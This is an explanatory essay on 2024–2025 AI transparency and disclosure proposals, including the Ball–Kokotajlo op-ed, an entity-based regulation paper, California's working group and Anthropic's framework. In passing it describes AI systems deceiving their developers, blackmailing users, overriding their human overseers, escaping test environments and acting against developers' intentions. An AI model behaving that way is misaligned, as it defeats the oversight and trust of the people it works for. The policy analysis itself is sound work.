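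Labenz had his own doubts about the paper because, as he recalled, its best results came from making the stronger model more willing to override its weaker teacher, which in practice would be humanity. Kokotajlo was more hopeful about the technique but did not expect it to work either. He valued the appendix because the team had published it and outsiders could criticise it, and he wanted every company to publish several such plans. Publishing the appendix is an example of what he hoped safety cases would do. However, his account of OpenAI's thinking is that of one former employee, and he had left six months earlier.

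### Whether to trust the companies

Kokotajlo argued that people in a company fighting to beat its competitors will persuade themselves that going ahead is right and will systematically underestimate the risks, so his distrust does not depend on executives lying.

Ball thought AI safety advocates were obsessed with OpenAI. He had followed Apple closely when he was young and remembered years of confident predictions that it was about to collapse. He saw OpenAI as a young company going through the turmoil of very fast growth, and he considered the leading developers fairly responsible. But he said that his hunch about OpenAI's internal culture should not decide how the country approached the matter, which was part of his case for transparency.

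Safety cases are well suited to countering the self-deception that Kokotajlo described, because a company that believed its own faulty reasoning would publish it and outsiders could find the fault. They are a poor remedy for deliberate deception, since a company willing to mislead the public could write a misleading safety case. The four measures rely on employees to counter deliberate deception.

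### Disclosure as a resting place or a first step

Ball and Kokotajlo could support the same measures because they expected different results. Ball hoped disclosure would make self-governance work, while Kokotajlo hoped it would prepare the public for what he called more "weighty" regulation. Regular disclosures might disappoint Kokotajlo by reassuring legislators so well that they do nothing more, or disappoint Ball by alarming them into passing the kind of law he opposes.

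They have kept to these positions since. Ball told Robert Wiblin in an interview that government in a democracy is supposed to react to the public instead of getting ahead of it. Kokotajlo, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that Rodriguez and Cox published, described a plan whose first principle was to buy time by slowing AI research and whose second was "total research transparency".

Zvi Mowshowitz also saw disclosure as a first step, and wanted a public debate about further action once people knew what the companies were doing. He thought any information too dangerous for the public should still go to the government. Soon afterwards, in *AI #91*, he praised most of Ball's suggestions for the incoming Trump administration on a practical level, but noted that their fundamental disagreements remained.

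### The charge of "safety washing"

Some critics on Twitter accused Kokotajlo of "safety washing", or making weak precautions look rigorous, because he used the term "safety case" loosely. As he understood it, a safety case in other industries must follow strict rules and may need a numerical estimate of risk based on a model of the system. His critics thought that a document without that rigour should not be called a safety case.

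Kokotajlo replied that he was asking for something simpler that would start short and grow as the public demanded more. The critics are right about the name, since anyone who knows the term from engineering will expect more than a paragraph. Kokotajlo's answer is reasonable for weak models, but for strong ones it relies on public expectations rising before the danger does.

Experience with the companies' existing documents gives some support to both sides. Transformer's 2025 article *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, which cites the op-ed, quotes an independent analysis of OpenAI's biological tests on o1-preview. The analyst could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and was not sure that OpenAI could tell either. A company can evidently publish a lot without answering the main question, but the analyst could only find this gap because OpenAI had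 published its tests.

### Bad faith and missing whistleblowers

Labenz worried that a company could obey the rules while defeating their purpose. It could abandon its model spec and train its models only to win users' approval, which it might present as the more democratic choice. It could also restrict what its employees knew, or get rid of those most likely to report it. Labenz thought a version of this was already happening as staff left, voluntarily or otherwise.

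Ball agreed that rules often worsen the problem they address, but he doubted that these would distort research much, because companies need alignment techniques to make good products and would not treat them merely as an expense. Kokotajlo mostly agreed for the time being, since he estimated that companies spent less than 10% of their computing power and labour on alignment, but he expected a real conflict later. For example, researchers might find a reliable way to read a model's reasoning, but keeping that reasoning readable might triple the computing power needed for the same performance. A company would then have to choose between a system it has good reason to think is safe and one that needs a third of the computing power. It would be most tempted to drop or blur its public commitments just when they mattered most.

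Ball thought internal secrecy was growing anyway for security reasons. OpenAI had put Paul Nakasone, formerly of the National Security Agency, on its board and had hired a well-regarded chief information security officer. Ball hoped public documents would compensate by attracting outside criticism, which would reach employees through Twitter and their social lives in San Francisco. This is one of his weaker answers, because employees who know nothing about a secret project cannot apply outside criticism to it or report it.

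He described the whistleblower measure as a bet. He guessed that about 250 people really matter at these companies, that many of them have high integrity, and that the companies cannot do without many of the people who would speak up. Kokotajlo thought the protections were worth having but incomplete, because companies might push out everyone inclined to report or exclude them from important decisions. The bet looks sound if the threat is mass dismissal, which would be costly and conspicuous, but much less sound if companies can leave likely whistleblowers out of meetings.

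Kokotajlo also wanted a useful channel for whistleblowers, preferably an anonymous hotline to a government body with technical expertise, such as the AI Safety Institute. An employee who thought the company was making a dangerous technical decision could ask for a second opinion, and officials might say it was fine or very serious. The hotline was also meant to hold companies to their promises. Kokotajlo cited an early release of GPT-4 in India that had hurt nobody but, by his account, broke a review procedure the companies had set up themselves.

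Companies could improve their internal reporting channels without waiting for a law. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that employees may be the only people able to spot some dangers. It asks companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies so that employees can compare them and the public can suggest improvements. Publication would have helped someone in Labenz's position in 2022, who did not know where to take a concern, but companies could still ignore the concerns they receive.

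### Outside testing

Labenz asked why they had not also required outside inspectors to examine models during training. Kokotajlo fully supported this and expected Ball to refuse, but Ball objected mainly to having the government do it. He feared that government testers would focus on politically embarrassing output and neglect the serious risks, leaving the public with a system that avoided offensive output but might still kill everyone.

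Ball preferred what he called private governance, modeled on insurance. Merchants needed a way to deal with lost ships, and over centuries private institutions developed that combined specialist knowledge with a public function. Ball wanted independent evaluators to develop similarly. He named Haize Labs and METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and he saw some role for the AI Safety Institute. He also wanted evaluators to answer more ordinary questions, such as whether doctors or lawyers can rely on a model. Kokotajlo agreed that governments had botched many things. He said he supported government testing only for lack of a better option and would be glad if Ball could offer one.

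By the end of the interview, both men accepted that outsiders should check the companies, but they disagreed about who should employ the inspectors. Private inspectors have to depend on the companies for access. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by someone who had just spent months informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI, objects that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance any information they want to publish. An evaluator may therefore know things it cannot tell the public. One reader of the Transformer article similarly complained that calls for transparency had become a mantra, and that somebody needed to work out which kinds of audit were possible under confidentiality agreements and security rules.

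In the same article, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued for outside checks because AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework." The article presents third-party audits as an alternative to relying on whistleblowers. Wildeford also defended disclosure as light regulation, since it means asking companies for information without telling them what to do.

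Critics raised the same objection after California passed a disclosure law, SB 53, in 2025. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) contrasts the law with nuclear regulation, which uses inspections and institutional monitoring, and concludes that the law is not enough. Ball and Kokotajlo had no full answer to this objection in 2024. Neither claimed that companies' own reports would be sufficient, and they left testing out of a proposal that both could sign.

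### Regulation and state power

Ball's most distinctive objection to regulation is that it brings companies and the state closer together. Labenz had pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had changed how he talked about China. Eighteen months earlier Altman had advised against planning around guesses about what China might do, but by 2024 he was writing that the future would belong either to "our" AI or to "theirs". Ball thought this was predictable, because regulation requires executives and officials to spend time together. He could not imagine OpenAI having close relations with the US government while contradicting it on China, and he expected the companies to come to see themselves as instruments of American power. He included himself in the criticism because he worked at a Washington think tank.

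Nobody in the interview answered him directly. Publishing documents should create fewer of these ties than licensing or regular inspection. But the federal government could still receive some of the most sensitive information, because Ball wanted whistleblowers to report to federal offices.

A private channel to a federal office would be of little use to a whistleblower in the scenario in Kokotajlo's 2025 essay, where the president already shares the company's secret and his first thought about a whistleblower is "Traitor!" Kokotajlo added in a note that the White House could help suppress or discredit the complaint. The California officials named in SB 1047, by contrast, do not answer to the president.

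## Ball and Ramakrishnan on which companies should have to disclose

Ball and Kokotajlo addressed their four measures to frontier developers but never defined the term. Magazine readers could guess which four companies they meant, but a statute has to let any company work out whether the rules apply to it. Ball took up this problem with Ketan Ramakrishnan, an associate professor at Yale Law School, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in July 2025. They argued that the law should identify large AI developers by a feature of the company, such as its research spending. SB 1047 had instead identified models by their training compute and cost, and other bills regulated particular uses of AI. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

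### Ramakrishnan's earlier position

Kokotajlo had openly campaigned for SB 1047. Ramakrishnan's record is harder to classify. He works on tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, and is associate reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Ketan Ramakrishnan*.

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (May 2024) argued that AI developers already owed a duty of reasonable care to anyone they foreseeably put at risk. If a company's researchers asked a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escaped the test environment and damaged millions of machines, the company might well be liable under existing law. But they saw limits to liability, since a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. If they had to choose between tort law and administrative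 regulation, they would probably choose regulation. They also advised against giving AI companies a broad, unconditional shield from lawsuits. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) thought they understated the case for liability, and replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that it addresses the core problem directly.

Shortly before the legislature's final vote on SB 1047, Ramakrishnan discussed the bill by phone with Gary Marcus, an AI critic who supported it. Marcus writes in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that Ramakrishnan thought its liability provisions mostly clarified what would probably be the law anyway, and that he saw value in this because the law cannot deter people who do not know it applies to them. These comments were favorable to the bill but did not endorse it.

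Five days before the veto, Ramakrishnan published an op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". He suggested that prescriptive regulation might be premature, since highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He revised that view in a 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that such capabilities were now emerging and that lawsuits after the fact could not be the main response.

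Ball's views were closer to those of Ramakrishnan, his co-author on the Carnegie paper, than to those of Kokotajlo, his co-author on the op-ed. Shortly before working with Ball, Ramakrishnan had shared some of his doubts about prescriptive rules. The two disagreed mainly about liability. Ball and Rozenshtein had argued that developers could not know what reasonable care required of them, while Ramakrishnan thought developers already had a duty to take it. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball accepted that tort liability always exists in the background unless a statute removes it. But in *Where We Are Headed Part II*, he pointed out that America had eliminated or severely limited this liability for railways, telecommunications, electricity and the internet when customers misused them. The Carnegie paper mostly sets aside the merits of SB 1047 and focuses on how a law should decide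 which companies to cover.

### What a compute threshold misses

Legislators had sensible reasons for counting training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that training compute is strongly correlated with capability for a given type of model. Compute is also fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold exempts small developers because the largest training runs cost so much. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could use compute to roughly predict what a planned training run would produce and prepare for it.

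Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted the use of a rough proxy because the law often relies on them. They noted that no research had identified 10^26 operations as the point where models become dangerous, and that most supporters of SB 1047 had chosen it simply to capture the generation after GPT-4. But they argued that training compute was becoming a poor guide to what a model can do.

Their main evidence is a pair of models that OpenAI released in September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason through a problem before answering, and the model performed much better than other frontier models in mathematics and coding. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many frontier models in those subjects. People disagree about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, but it almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini. Within months, another small OpenAI model, o3-mini,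 matched the full o1 in both subjects.

OpenAI did not publish the size of o1-mini. The paper relies on a figure of about 100 billion parameters from Microsoft researchers, who may have revealed it by accident and may have been wrong. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. By that rule, a model of this size would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, roughly ten times what developers of large open-weight models reported using in 2024. The conclusion would therefore hold even with a sizeable error in the estimate.

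These models also get better at many tasks when they are given more computing time for each answer. A company can therefore improve a finished model's results without increasing the number of operations used to train it. Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon adopted the same approach. In February 2025, Caputo had raised the related problem that rules built around ever-larger pretraining runs would work less well if developers stopped relying on such runs.

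Even the quantity being measured was becoming harder to define. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, had once used about 99% of the training budget. By 2025 observers thought that later stages used 10% to 20%, and many expected that share to grow. A legislature would have to decide whether to count the computing power used when:

- one model generates synthetic data to train another;
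- a training run fails and the company repeats part of it;
- an experimental technique yields no improvement;
- a model keeps learning after release.

It would also have to decide what to do if a company used a covered model to help invent a more efficient design, then used that design to train a new model below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan agreed that lawmakers could answer these questions, but they worried that states would answer them differently, so that a model might fall under the law in one state and not in another. They also worried that companies would have a reason to keep their totals just below the threshold, and that regulators would respond by auditing training records, which would be expensive and would not improve safety.

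A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as computing power gets cheaper, because it comes to cover models that are no longer near the frontier. An agency could keep raising the threshold, but that would not help if training compute had become a worse measure of capability.

The criticism is convincing against a law that regulates each model separately by its training compute, but weaker against one that uses the threshold to identify companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected that within a few years the most powerful models would pass any threshold then under discussion. If a law covered everything a developer did once any of its models passed 10^26, it would not matter that o1-mini was small. They considered this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step, though lawmakers would still have to define training compute.

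### Why not regulate dangerous models directly?

A law could drop the proxy and apply to any model that shows a dangerous property, such as a persistent tendency to deceive its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's best objection is that this would discourage careful testing, since a company could avoid regulation by never testing for the property. That would be especially harmful because the public depends heavily on these companies to discover what their models can do.

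Ramakrishnan had made a similar point about lawsuits when he warned, writing with van der Merwe and others, that developers might avoid investigating or documenting risks because a plaintiff could later use the records to prove negligence.

Researchers also disagreed about which properties were dangerous and how to measure them. Such properties would probably appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought the law should help resolve these disagreements, so it should be able to take effect before they were resolved.

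The Center for Data Innovation nevertheless prefers a definition based on capabilities. It wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop one with the private sector and keep it current. This would spare legislators the technical work, but it would remove a developer's incentive not to look for those capabilities only if someone else did the testing or the developer had to test regardless of what it expected to find.

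Some risks do not come from the properties of a single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret and use it to build powerful models. A saboteur on the staff might disable safety-critical systems, or the company might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such sabotage. In another of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable autonomous agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Each might be fairly safe alone, but together they could pose a serious risk that model-by-model rules could miss.

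### Texas HB 1709 and the regulation of uses

In his veto message, Newsom had leaned towards regulating AI according to where people use it. Proponents of that approach say it leaves developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan responded by pointing to Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. There had been proposals with the same basic framework in at least a dozen states.

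HB 1709 would have applied a form of civil rights law to AI. Developers, distributors and business users would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services such as banking, insurance and health care, or to opportunities such as jobs. The bill defined decisions to include the smaller choices that lead up to a final one.

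Suppose an employer advertises a vacancy on social media, where the platform's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement and therefore who applies. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill, the employer might have to write an impact assessment just for posting the advertisement. The same might apply if a language model helped to draft the job description. Oddly, the employer in their example is a small business, although they say the bill exempted users that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small. The example works for a larger employer, if a court accepts such a broad reading.

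Ball and Ramakrishnan expected HB 1709's paperwork to deter some companies from using AI and to push decisions about it up to senior managers. They cited Jeffrey Ding's finding that much of the economic benefit of general-purpose technologies comes from wide, decentralised experimentation. A narrower definition of "decision" would reduce this problem, so HB 1709 is better evidence against careless drafting than against regulating uses of AI in general.

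Their more basic objection would apply even to a well-drafted bill. If training has made a model deceptive, its users usually cannot detect or correct this, and they may be the people it deceives. It makes little sense to make users responsible for preventing an AI system from blackmailing them. Legislators would also have to foresee the important uses of AI, when its main attraction is that people keep finding new ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan still accepted some rules on particular uses, but not as the first resort for frontier risks.

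### The $1 billion definition

Under the alternative, the law applies to a company once it meets a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan compared banks with drug makers. American law regulates medicines largely one product at a time, since a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of anything the manufacturer does later. Much financial regulation applies to the institution, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They thought a widely used AI system was more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on the developer's continuing work against attacks such as jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to defeat a model's safeguards.

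Their sample statute defines a "covered frontier developer" as an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The second term means work intended to develop or train advanced models on extensive and diverse data, with the express or foreseeable aim that the models perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason roughly as well as a typical person or better.

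Ball and Ramakrishnan offered this spending threshold only as an illustration, and Ball later reused the approach in his own draft federal law. Legislators could choose a different amount, count only spending on computing power, or combine several tests. A high threshold would exempt startups and let the government concentrate its few technical experts on a handful of companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

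Spending can also be hard to define. A company may use the same chips for research and for serving customers, or receive computing power from a partner in exchange for shares. But courts and accountants have much more experience with such questions than with synthetic data. A company that wanted to stay below $1 billion would also have to give up research, a large sacrifice just to avoid disclosure. As AI budgets grow, however, a fixed $1 billion threshold will capture companies further from the frontier, and lawmakers would eventually have to raise it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected a spending threshold to need such updates much less often than a compute threshold.

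Once a company meets the test, its duty to disclose no longer depends on whether a model counts as new. A rule that requires disclosure for each new model is hard to apply to small updates, combinations of old models, and new software built around an existing one. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, the developer might instead report at regular intervals whether it had discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system it was training, storing or deploying. It would also describe its tests and precautions. Between reports, it might have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, whether the company called it a release, an update or a new training method.

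The regular reports would fill a gap in the TIME proposal, which set no deadline for announcing a capability. A duty to report discovered capabilities could still discourage companies from looking for them. Requiring companies to describe their tests would partly address this, because readers could see when a company had done little testing.

Model specs would work in a similar way. A company could publish one spec for all its models or several, as long as every model and system it offered to the public was covered by an up-to-date spec. The company would also decide what counted as a separate model. As Ball and Ramakrishnan framed it, the duty would not cover systems used only inside the company, a gap that was one of the weaknesses of the earlier proposal.

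### Two companies on opposite sides of the line

A company could spend $3 billion a year on covered research and train four small reasoning models with 5 × 10^25 operations each. A rule that applies only to individual models trained with at least 10^26 operations would cover none of them, even though together they use 2 × 10^26. The company might then find that fifty copies of its best model, run in parallel, can break into computer networks that a single copy cannot.

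The sample statute would cover the company from the start because of its spending. The company's next regular report would have to include the discovery and the company's tests and precautions. If the company decided before then to give the fifty-copy system to its own engineers, and that decision carried a substantial added risk of severe harm, it would have to disclose the decision too.

The compute rule might have covered the company if it counted computation differently. Suppose another model used 6 × 10^25 operations to generate training data for the company's best model. If the law counts those operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the best model exceeds the threshold, although the model and its dangers are the same.

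A startup that spends $400 million a year might put $120 million of it into training one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have covered this model, because its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The sample statute exempts the startup, even if its model is as dangerous as anything the larger company has built. If the price of computing power halved, the same training run would cost $60 million and SB 1047 would no longer cover it either, although a rule based only on operations still would.

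A law could cover both companies by applying to any developer that either spends $1 billion or trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. But that would bring back the disputes over how to count operations.

### Subsidiaries and smaller developers

A company might try to escape a spending rule by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that the law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can sometimes look past a corporation to its owners, labour law can treat closely connected businesses as one employer, and banking regulators ask whether companies are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also thought that evasion would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

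This is a good answer for a finished statute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text refers to "an individual or entity" and does not require adding up the spending of related companies. A drafter should add one sentence requiring this, because otherwise regulators would have to persuade a court to combine the spending.

The case of the startup is harder to answer. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought smaller models might prove as dangerous as the largest. A $1 billion spending test would leave out more developers than that bill would have. Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded that company-based rules might be inadequate if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. But they argued that such rules would still be necessary, because the leading companies would face risks that others did not, such as sophisticated deception by their most capable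 agents.

Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that they had no very good answer for everyone else. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had the dangerous systems, a second company-based rule might cover them, though probably not for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. They were more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models. Their defence is reasonable if the law is meant to reveal new dangers, which will usually appear first at the leading companies, but much less reassuring if it is meant to stop every dangerous model.

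### The duties they left open

Ball and Ramakrishnan endorsed transparency only in general terms, writing that "meaningful transparency requirements of some kind" seemed prudent and warranted. They cited Ball and Kokotajlo's op-ed as one such proposal. They did not settle how detailed the disclosures should be, how often companies should make them, or whether they should go to the public, the government or somebody else. The paper does not discuss whistleblower protection, which Ball had called essential the previous autumn.

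Ball and Ramakrishnan also described a range of duties stronger than disclosure, without endorsing any. A developer might have to adopt a plan for managing its risks, appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or bring in independent safety auditors before its riskiest decisions. The strictest example was the regime for nuclear power stations, with operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances. They said they might disagree with each other about these details.

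Ramakrishnan has since supported requirements well beyond the minimum. In his 2026 article, he concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and must empower officials or independent private firms to make sure developers do so competently.

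## Other proposals of 2025 that settled on disclosure

Ball and Ramakrishnan set out which companies should have to disclose information but left open what they should disclose. A group of experts chosen by Newsom addressed that question in a June 2025 report, and Anthropic answered it more briefly in July. In November, Kokotajlo signed another joint list, this time with two well-known sceptics of fast AI progress.

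### The working group Newsom set up with his veto

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to help California develop "workable guardrails" for generative AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, which later published Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper. Newsom's office wrote in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that the three would work on the kind of empirical analysis his veto message had called for.

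Li had criticised SB 1047, and Fortune (2024) noted that her own AI startup had raised $230 million. The bill's supporters had little reason to expect a group she helped to lead to back new duties for developers, so its support is better evidence of agreement than support from another safety organisation would have been.

The group published a draft in March 2025. It earned praise, according to CalMatters (2025), and received more than 60 sets of comments. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on June 17 and took no position on any particular bill. Its reviewers ranged from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has called for more transparency about AI risks, to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to change the world slowly.

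### Lessons from tobacco, oil and the internet

The working group started from a dilemma described in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led. Rules based on little evidence may be useless, but a government that waits for better evidence may act too late. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favoured rules that produce evidence, and looked at older industries to see what happens without such rules.

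Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, put a single line on cigarette packs warning that smoking "may be hazardous". The companies had lobbied for that line and fought stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. Weaker federal rules also preempted the states' efforts, which made tobacco a pointed example in a state whose AI laws Ball and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to override. The companies' secrecy eventually cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years of a 1998 settlement.

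Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argued that outside risk assessments could have given officials the same evidence earlier.

Their internet example is a reason to act early on AI, but not to choose disclosure over other rules. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines online, and within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of them. Researchers already knew about the underlying weaknesses, but the network's early design made them hard to remove.

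Some people who commented on the draft objected that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco companies were, because they already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. Bommasani and colleagues had themselves warned readers not to assume that the motives were the same. The examples are also selective, because the dangers that tobacco and oil companies hid turned out to be real. They show how much harm secrecy can do, but not how often an industry has something to hide. They do establish that a company can hold excellent evidence of a danger while telling the public that nobody knows, which is nearly enough to justify a disclosure law.

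Tobacco companies had distorted public understanding even after independent scientists published their findings, so Bommasani and colleagues also wanted someone to verify what AI companies report. They called this approach "trust but verify".

### What the working group recommended

Bommasani and colleagues wanted to know more about how developers obtain training data, manage risks, protect model weights and test models before release, and about how people use the models afterwards. They cited an index that Bommasani had also led, in which 14 developers scored on average 47% in 2024 for disclosing risks, 31% for disclosing what they did about those risks, and 15% for disclosing their models' effects after release. The group generally preferred publication to private reports to officials, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to spot harm.

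They thought safety cases were among the useful documents. They did not ask for model specs or for announcements when a model in training reaches a new capability, which Ball and Kokotajlo had proposed. They asked for more on testing than the op-ed did. A developer would explain how much time and access outside testers had, whether it had paid them, and what it had forbidden them to reveal. Readers could then give less weight to a reassuring result from a tester who had seen the model only briefly.

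Many companies' terms of service forbid independent safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks losing access or being sued. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a "safe harbour", a legal protection for good-faith testing, and the working group later supported the idea. Ball should find this easier to accept than government inspection, since no official has to test anything. But a safe harbour protects only people who already have access, so it would not help anyone examine a model that a company uses only internally.

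The group suggested that legislators consider protecting employees who report a danger or a breach of company safety policy, even if nobody has broken a law. This would help an engineer whose company delays an announcement that it promised but was not legally required to make. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, welcomed the draft's section on whistleblowers and called such protections light-touch and friendly to innovation. However, the group deliberately left out enforcement and non-disclosure agreements. If a law allows such agreements to stand, other employees could face the same choice Kokotajlo did when he left OpenAI.

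The working group also addressed incident reporting, which the op-ed had left out, and outlined a system in which developers must report harm and users may. Bommasani and colleagues advised starting with a short list of harms and extending it as officials learned more, because broad criteria in other fields have brought in so many reports that the important ones were hard to find. They acknowledged that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines. They also suggested that a developer might earn an exemption from mandatory reporting if it tested a model well before release and published a summary. This looks unwise, because incident reports are most useful for catching what the tests missed.

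The group agreed with Ball and Ramakrishnan that training compute alone should not determine which developers a law covers. But it warned against generic tests of company size, such as the number of employees, because a small company like DeepSeek can build an influential model. This criticism only partly applies to Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, because that test counts only spending on AI research.

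None of the report's 145 references cites work by Ball or Kokotajlo, though a footnote cites "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", the 2024 open letter from AI company employees that Kokotajlo helped organise. The reference list therefore contains no evidence that the op-ed influenced the group, although either man could have sent comments, which the group kept anonymous.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described California's later disclosure bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) said the resulting law built on them.

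### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic had welcomed the working group's March draft, especially its emphasis on transparency. In June 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in The New York Times that lawmakers should write transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. A month later the company published its own proposal for such rules, which a state, Congress or an international body could adopt.

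Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed rules that would cover only the largest developers. It suggested two possible cut-offs, about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The choice between them matters because a startup that earns $150 million a year and spends $400 million on research would be covered by the revenue test but not the spending test.

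Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a two-page outline, would require a covered company to publish and follow a safety framework, which Anthropic calls a "secure development framework". In it, the company would, among other things, name an officer responsible for compliance, explain how it can change the framework, and describe how employees can raise concerns. The company would also publish a model card whenever it released a new model or added a substantial new capability to an old one, and certify that it had complied with its framework. It could redact trade secrets and dangerous details but would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction. Ball and Kokotajlo had allowed redactions without that condition.

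Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than SB 1047's. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and significant harm from models acting autonomously against their developers' and users' intentions. It would not cover a person using a model to attack the electric grid.

The main offence would be making intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but Anthropic proposed no amounts, and companies would have 30 days to correct a violation. That grace period is reasonable for a late document, but the outline makes no exception for deliberate lies, where it is hard to defend.

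Anthropic also used the ban on lying to protect whistleblowers. Existing law often protects employees who report illegal conduct, so making false statements about safety illegal would extend those protections to employees who report them. This would cover an engineer who reports that her company certified security measures it had never installed, but not one who reports that a model might kill people when her company has honestly published a weak plan. SB 1047's whistleblower section would have protected both.

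Anthropic had a commercial interest in the July framework. It acknowledged that the safety framework companies would have to adopt was "akin to" its own Responsible Scaling Policy, so it would have had to change little to comply. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, a response to Amodei's June essay, argued that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way. Applied to the July framework, this objection is weak for startups, which are exempt, but stronger for Anthropic's large rivals. Transformer had reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no model card. A duty to publish on release day would have changed both companies' behaviour more than Anthropic's.

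Those lapses are also a good public reason for the rule. Anthropic argued that a law would stop companies, itself included, from withdrawing voluntary disclosures as their models became more powerful. The framework requires no independent audits or incident reports, and a company would not have to publish a system card for a model it used only internally.

### Kokotajlo and the sceptics of fast progress

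On November 12, 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. The title refers to two widely read works from that April. "AI 2027", by Kokotajlo and others, describes a scenario in which companies automate AI research and AI quickly becomes far more capable than people. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

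Kapoor and Narayanan are not deregulators in Ball's sense. They doubt that laboratory progress will quickly transform the world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI would be able to do virtually everything the best people can do was 2030. His co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen put it at 2035 and 2033, respectively.

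The article grew partly out of a two-day workshop that CSET hosted in July. Participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who attended, wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

Their point on transparency contains five recommendations:

- The law or some other rule should require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures.
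- Independent auditors should regularly evaluate the safety of AI systems during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection.
- Independent researchers should have safe harbours.
- Developers should publish detailed reports on how and why they believe their systems are safe.

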